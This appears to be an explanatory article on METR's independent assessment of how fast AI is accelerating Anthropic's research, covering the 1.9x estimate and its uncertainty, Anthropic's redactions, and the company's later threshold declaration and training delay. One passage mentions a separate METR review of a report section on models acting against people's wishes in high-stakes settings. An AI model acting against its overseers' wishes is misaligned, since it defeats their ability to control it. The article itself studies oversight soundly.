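METR also measured the speed-up and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as the review. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

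METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as figures on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR got more information than it had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and refused a few. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun any of the tests on them.

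METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR explains that they spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and commenting on its work, and that it believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably made the study better, but it also meant that METR drew its own conclusions from evidence the interested party had gathered. METR had to trust Anthropic's data, unlike the pollution inspectors in Gujarat, who could take their own samples from the chimney.

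### How solid is the figure of 1.9?

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Those models also made it look more likely that the earlier rise was a real change in the trend rather than a single jump. An outsider working only from released models would have had weaker evidence of acceleration.

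The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would put Anthropic far beyond its threshold.

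METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR's overall judgment also drew on other evidence, including some it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some members disagreed. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

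METR gave several reasons it might be wrong. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But METR might be underestimating the acceleration if Anthropic is automating more of its research and that automation speeds up progress further.

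### How much of it comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. It called the guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the answer.

AI's share of the rise matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns research that AI has sped up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Someone who counts only AI's contribution could therefore accept METR's central figures and still put Anthropic below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

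In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

Even if the employees were right, Anthropic wouldn't be producing better models 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to develop a model is work that staff can speed up, and the other half is waiting for computers to finish training runs. Making the first half 12 times as fast would cut the total time to about 54% of the original (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the company would develop models only about 1.8 times as fast. Some of the extra experiments might also be worthless. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas.

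### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

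Readers can see METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, for example, but not most of the reasoning behind it. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that answer and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't judge whether METR should have changed its mind again.

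Redaction does more damage when the missing evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Equally honest evaluators could have reached different conclusions from the same material. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

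There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the wording of the August report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. But METR has the ties to Anthropic that critics complain about, and its team was divided, so a second evaluator with the same access would have been especially useful.

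Heavy redactions don't mean that an evaluator had little freedom or learned little. Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of another section of the August report, on models acting against people's wishes in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from its internal version of the report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. The evaluators who spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's research data had far more information worth redacting.

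### A road map for rivals

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he helps decide when the company has crossed its own thresholds.

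His argument is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to make its models twice as good at helping with research, publishing the details could help competitors do the same and speed up the whole industry. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from this concern and how much from wanting to stay ahead, because either motive would lead Anthropic to remove the same passages.

The argument is a reason not to publish the details, but Anthropic could still show the full report to a second evaluator or a government agency that had agreed to keep it secret. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Each extra reader could leak the report, but a small group could check METR's reasoning without making the details available to every competitor.

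McCandlish's argument also doesn't explain the wording of the August report. A competitor learns very little about how to speed up research from the sentence "our best estimate is just below two, and we may have passed it", so Anthropic didn't need to write "not yet" to protect its methods. Anthropic let METR reveal the estimate in November, so by then it evidently didn't consider the number too sensitive to publish.

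### What happened after the February review

In February, Anthropic argued in the equivalent section of its first risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR reviewed that section in May and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including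 METR's own tests.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text, and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes. In that review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR again said it didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

The August report came closer to what METR had asked for. Anthropic now estimated how much AI was accelerating its research short of full automation, and the report's private version included leading indicators, which METR had recommended. The report also described the risk as low rather than very low. METR's criticism may have prompted some of these changes, but Anthropic's models had also improved a lot since February. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models had reached the top of the scale on Anthropic's best task-based tests, so those tests no longer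 gave much reassurance. Anthropic would therefore have needed other evidence even without METR's criticism.

### "Not yet" becomes "met"

On 10 November, five days after METR's reports appeared, Anthropic amended its prospectus to state that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In an earlier amendment, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the new filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

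The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but the earlier amendment shows that Anthropic was already close to making it. Anthropic also had a new reason to be careful, because it can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a prospectus, whereas it wrote the August risk report under its own policy. Investors may also have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up, so the admission wasn't purely against its interests. Still, basing an early warning on a forecast is the cautious choice, since it brings the security work forward.

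McCandlish had promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of the speed-up, where the company stood against its policy, and new safety and security measures. Amodei set out some of those measures on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed its next training run, set a waiting period for new models, and put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that it had also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards.

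METR's published findings can't have caused the training delay. Ten days before METR published anything about the acceleration, Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it was postponing training a new model by more than a month. METR's staff had been asking questions inside the company since August, so they may still have had some influence.

Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of Anthropic's motives, asks how anyone outside the company would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November start date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its preparations are good enough to begin. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, because the company could get into trouble for inventing it. METR's embedded team may be able to check the training records, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to publish any dates the company considers confidential.
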